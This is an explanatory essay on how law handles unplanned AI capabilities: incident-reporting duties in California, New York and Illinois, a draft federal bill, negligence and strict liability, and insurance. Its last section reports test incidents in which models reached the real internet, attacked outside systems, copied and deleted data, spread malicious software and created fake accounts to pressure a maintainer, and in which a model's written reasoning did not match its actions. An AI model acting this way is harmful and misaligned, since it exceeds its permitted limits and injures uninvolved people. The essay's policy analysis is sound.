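If every test misses an unplanned capability, people may first discover it when it hurts somebody. Rules triggered by harm apply even if nobody wanted, advertised or measured the capability. A law can require the developer to report an incident, let the government stop a model when a defined harm is close, or make the developer pay for the damage.

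Although no rule triggered by harm has to depend on what the developer knew, many do, because legislators and courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for something nobody could have expected.

### Reporting duties in three states

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

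- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

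Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. According to the law's opening findings, incident reports should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. But if a developer discovered that its model could shut down a power grid, it wouldn't have to file an incident report until the model caused serious harm or deceived the company. A large developer might have to mention the ability in its published risk assessment.

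New York and Illinois adopted nearly identical definitions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments with lawmakers. The amended text is in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

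| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
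| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

When the deadline starts may matter as much as how long it is. A company in California might argue that it had suspicions but had not yet "discovered" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the company has the relevant facts, even if its managers avoid concluding that an incident occurred. None of the deadlines helps if nobody at the company reads the records containing those facts.

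In California and New York, every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but the main penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with little revenue could fail to report a fatal incident without facing these penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. These sums are small for such large companies, so the laws probably rely more on publicity and the Attorney General's attention than on fines.

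The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also set a 72-hour reporting deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm at all. Including incidents without harm is better for finding unplanned capabilities, because a near miss can reveal the same ability as a disaster. It would also produce more reports of minor events, and officials would need enough staff to sort through them.

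### Foreseeability inside the definition

California's definition of a catastrophic risk is almost the same as FRONTIER's. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through help with weapons, crime committed by a model without supervision, or loss of control. The definition therefore depends on both the amount of harm and whether the developer could have foreseen it.

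Suppose a customer uses a model to find a new way of making a poison and kills 60 people. The developer never lost control of the model, nobody stole its weights, and the model deceived no one, so under SB 53 the company must report the incident only if a catastrophic risk materialised. The company could argue that the model's skill with poisons was unforeseeable, and that there was therefore no catastrophic risk as the law defines it. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that SB 53's foreseeability condition applies to misuse but not to loss of control.

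The argument would be difficult to win in this case because the statute names chemical weapons, so a developer can hardly claim that the general danger was unimaginable. A court could still read "foreseeable" narrowly and ask whether this model's particular skill was predictable. The reporting duty would make more sense without the word, because reporting an incident doesn't assign blame to the company, and a government most needs to hear about the events that surprised everyone.

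The definition also excludes large harms that build up gradually. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person in each of 60 towns, no single incident would have more than 50 victims, and bad advice is not on the list of dangerous conduct anyway.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the danger would also have to be imminent.

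Independent evaluators would assess the models and report a danger of this kind to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department couldn't suspend the model on its own. It would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to suspend it. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

Some critics objected to the figures. TechSpot joked that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage wouldn't be a problem, and Tech Times UK reports the complaint that companies would be dictating "acceptable body counts". These criticisms are a little unfair, because any numerical threshold excludes cases just below it and the figures resemble those already in California's law. A government may also reasonably reserve its power to halt a product for extreme cases if other laws deal with smaller harms.

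The objections to the procedure are stronger. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects several. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or official standards, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. The judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

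The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including the three reporting laws, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. FRONTIER would override many of the same laws, but its regulator could set standards and issue a temporary order before a hearing.

A requirement that harm be imminent suits a model that is already attacking something, but not a newly discovered ability, because the timing of the harm depends on when somebody decides to use it. A judge might find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and still see no evidence that any particular novice was about to try. By the time such evidence appeared, an order against the developer might be too late.

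Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said they followed a framework the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research, but thinks Anthropic, which the executive branch has targeted, was mainly protecting itself. A targeted company has a fair reason to want a judge involved. Congress could involve one without the delay by letting the government suspend a model for a few days and requiring it to justify the order in court within that time.

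### Negligence and strict liability in figures

Developers face liability even without a new statute. As Lawfare explains, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to Fathom, courts decide what is reasonable by considering how likely and severe the harm was and how burdensome further precautions would have been.

The American judge Learned Hand put these considerations into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss of L that has probability P, omitting it is negligent when B < P × L.

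Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a 0.5% chance of $1 billion in harm. The expected loss is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so omitting the precaution is negligent. If it removed only a fifth of the risk, it would prevent $1 million in expected losses, and a reasonable company could decline to buy it. The precaution is worth $2 million only if it removes at least 40% of the risk.

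Now suppose the 0.5% chance comes from an ability that no reasonable developer would have thought of or found. The danger is just as great, but the court considers only what the developer should have known, so it has no expected loss to compare with the $2 million. It finds no negligence, and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay because the victims don't need to show fault.

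The older common-law strict liability may not go that far. It covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where the risk remains high even with reasonable care. *Insuring emerging risks (2024)* describes it as covering "any foreseeable harms" from such activities. A statute would have to drop the foreseeability condition to cover harms that nobody could have foreseen.

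| Case | Negligence | Common-law strict liability | Strict liability without foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risk, and the developer omitted a worthwhile precaution | Developer pays | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Foreseeable risk, and the developer took every worthwhile precaution | Victims bear the loss | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Unforeseeable risk | Victims bear the loss | Victims probably bear the loss | Developer pays |

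The middle column assumes that a court would treat AI development as abnormally dangerous, which is far from certain.

Strict liability also gives a company a financial reason to look for hidden dangers. Suppose a developer expects from experience that each new model contains a hidden risk of this size. A $1 million search has a 60% chance of finding the risk in time to remove it for $2 million. On average, the search saves 0.6 × ($5 million − $2 million), or $1.8 million, so a strictly liable company would pay for it. A court could also find a developer negligent for skipping such a search, but the victims would first have to prove that the search was worthwhile and would probably have found the danger. Most of the evidence they would need belongs to the developer.

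In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. Ramakrishnan, one of the two scholars who proposed regulating whole companies, gives a qualified defence of negligence, the common law's most general and flexible basis for a claim.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when a model does a lot of good. The developer of a model that helps find new medicines earns only part of the value the model creates, but strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm. The developer might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm. This argument is weaker when the harm is catastrophic, because a few wealthy companies can spread the cost much better than the victims can.

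### How specific the foreseeable harm must be

The outcome of a negligence case may depend on how the judge describes the accident. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) imagines an AI agent that controls household devices and turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps, starting a fire. The resident's lawyer will say that an agent with control of a stove can obviously cause a fire. The developer's lawyer will describe the exact chain of software errors and say that nobody could have predicted it.

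Abungu wants courts to consider the general category of harm, and to treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. This change would apply to the first stage of a claim, where a court decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty. The victim would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was closely enough connected to the injury. Weil and another scholar, Maarten Herbosch, also favour broad categories, but Abungu adds that developers shouldn't benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they choose designs that perform well but are hard to understand or predict.

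The point about choice is convincing when a company could have used simpler software to run the stove. It is weaker for the most capable models, because nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable one that people can fully understand. Even so, the company chose to sell the model and connect it to a stove.

Judging foreseeability by the category of harm would rule out many excuses based on unplanned capabilities. A developer that publishes a policy on hacking risks could hardly claim that harm from hacking was unforeseeable because its model used a new technique. It could still make that claim about a kind of harm that nobody had considered.

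### Risky agents without intentions

Some laws require intent, but an AI system can cause harm that no person intended. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a senator, the company's staff won't have seen the statement, and the chatbot doesn't have intentions in the way people do.

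*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) warns that requiring proof of a mental state, such as intent, could give companies immunity when they use software in place of people. It suggests two remedies that the law already uses for people and corporations. Courts can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They can also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where a person who said or did the same thing would be liable only if they acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

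In the senator's case, the court would treat the chatbot as a product that might have a defective design. It would consider whether the developer had chosen its training data carefully, tested for false accusations, installed filters and warned users. A user who deliberately prompted the chatbot for damaging stories about the senator and published them could also be liable, under the ordinary rules that apply to people.

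Ayres and Balkin argue that the law asks about a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect liberty. People who fear punishment for an honest mistake may stay silent, but a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened. The weakness of this argument is that the program's developer can be frightened. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse all questions about politicians' criminal records, including real convictions. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't normally excuse defamation just because listeners wanted to hear it, and that a reasonable-care standard is flexible enough to allow useful products.

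Making developers liable for unplanned abilities that reasonable testing would have revealed closes much of the gap that intent-based rules leave. Developers would not be liable for an ability that no reasonable effort could have found, except where the law already imposes strict liability on people.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) pays more attention to the system's own conduct. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies, and it proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. This could help where a statute requires intent, but courts would need reliable evidence about what happens inside a model.

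### Proposals to change who pays

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. It declares the development of the most advanced AI models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Such harm includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths from separate incidents within twelve months can be added together, whereas California's definition requires a single incident.

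Under the model bill, a developer can't defend itself by showing that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design", which directly covers unplanned capabilities. It also can't pass its liability to customers by contract. But for models with downloadable weights, the bill limits liability to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. This limit may be fair, since the developer can't control what others do with the weights, but it also gives developers more protection from liability for unforeseen harm if they release models they can't recall.

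The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. A company therefore couldn't avoid liability by proving that it didn't intend what its model did. The rule would be strict liability only if developers were liable even when they had taken reasonable care. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections.

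The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would go in the opposite direction. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol, would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. This protection encourages companies to publish safety plans, but it would make liability depend again on the developer's state of mind instead of on the harm alone. The worst effect would be on victims of dangerous abilities that the developer carelessly overlooked, because the developer would owe them nothing.

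### Causation, insurance and harm that money can't repair

Even strict liability requires proof that the model caused the harm. Suppose terrorists who plan a certain kind of attack succeed 30% of the time without a model and 50% of the time with one. The model then accounts for 20 of every 50 successful attacks that use it, or 40%. Civil courts usually require proof that the model more likely than not caused the harm, so without other evidence, every victim could lose. New York's RAISE Act also expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible.

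A company can't pay more than it has, which weakens its incentive to prevent accidents. In the earlier example of a 0.5% chance of $1 billion in harm, suppose the developer has only $200 million. It can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is $1 million. The company then has no financial reason to buy the $2 million precaution, even though it is still worth buying for society.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would charge about $5 million, plus its costs, and much less if the developer took the precaution. The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It also makes them share the cost of a large accident, but caps the industry's liability.

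AI is harder to insure than cars because insurers don't have decades of accident records from which to calculate a premium. Thousands of customers may also use the same model, so one hidden fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. An insurer has no better information than the developer about an ability that nobody has thought of. It might exclude unexpected behaviour from the policy, which would remove the cover where it is most useful.

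Compensation can replace a stolen payment or a damaged factory, but it can't bring back the victims of an epidemic, and a court can't recall weights that people have already copied. If a model caused a disaster large enough to destroy the courts or kill everyone who might sue, nobody could be held liable. A developer may still be more careful because it fears an ordinary lawsuit, but it has no additional financial reason to prevent harm far beyond what it could pay.

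### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, AI models caused real harm during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic has reported four such incidents. In each, the company told a Claude model doing a hacking exercise that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems. One model attacked a company with a name similar to that of the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

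In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The UK's AISI reported a separate incident from a July 2026 test of Mythos 5, run with internet access on and hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted. AISI repeated the scenario in October and found that stating that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models broke out of test environments and attacked other systems.

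Nobody at Anthropic appears to have wanted these attacks, so it would be hard to convict its staff of a crime that requires an intentional break-in. Negligence fits the facts much better. Anyone who gives a capable model a hacking exercise can foresee damage if the exercise is connected to the internet, and checking the connection takes little effort. The victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer had predicted the model's exact behaviour. A court might have to divide responsibility between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises.

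The incidents also show why it is hard to rely on a model's apparent intentions. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. It later found that stronger signs of a real connection, short of unambiguous proof, barely changed the model's actions, and concluded that its claims about the model's beliefs had been too strong. If the developer can't confidently establish what its model believed, a court will struggle to do so too, which is a reason to favour Ayres and Balkin's objective standards.

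These four incidents probably didn't require a report under California's definitions. Anthropic describes no deaths, bodily injuries or damage near $1 billion, and found no attempts to evade its oversight. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January, but Anthropic identified the attack only after a further review of its records in August. With such a delay, it matters little whether the reporting deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

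Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of personal data might count as such a breach. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, another public software repository. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal to the EU's AI Office.

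On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market or into service. If the exemption covers a test that accidentally reaches the internet, the Commission may have no power over these incidents, even though many unplanned capabilities first appear during testing.

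The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and Anthropic meant its exercises to stay inside a simulation. A rule about harm could therefore fail to apply because of what the developer intended. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if all development were exempt. The Commission would have a stronger case over models already on sale. AISI's test took place in July, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.
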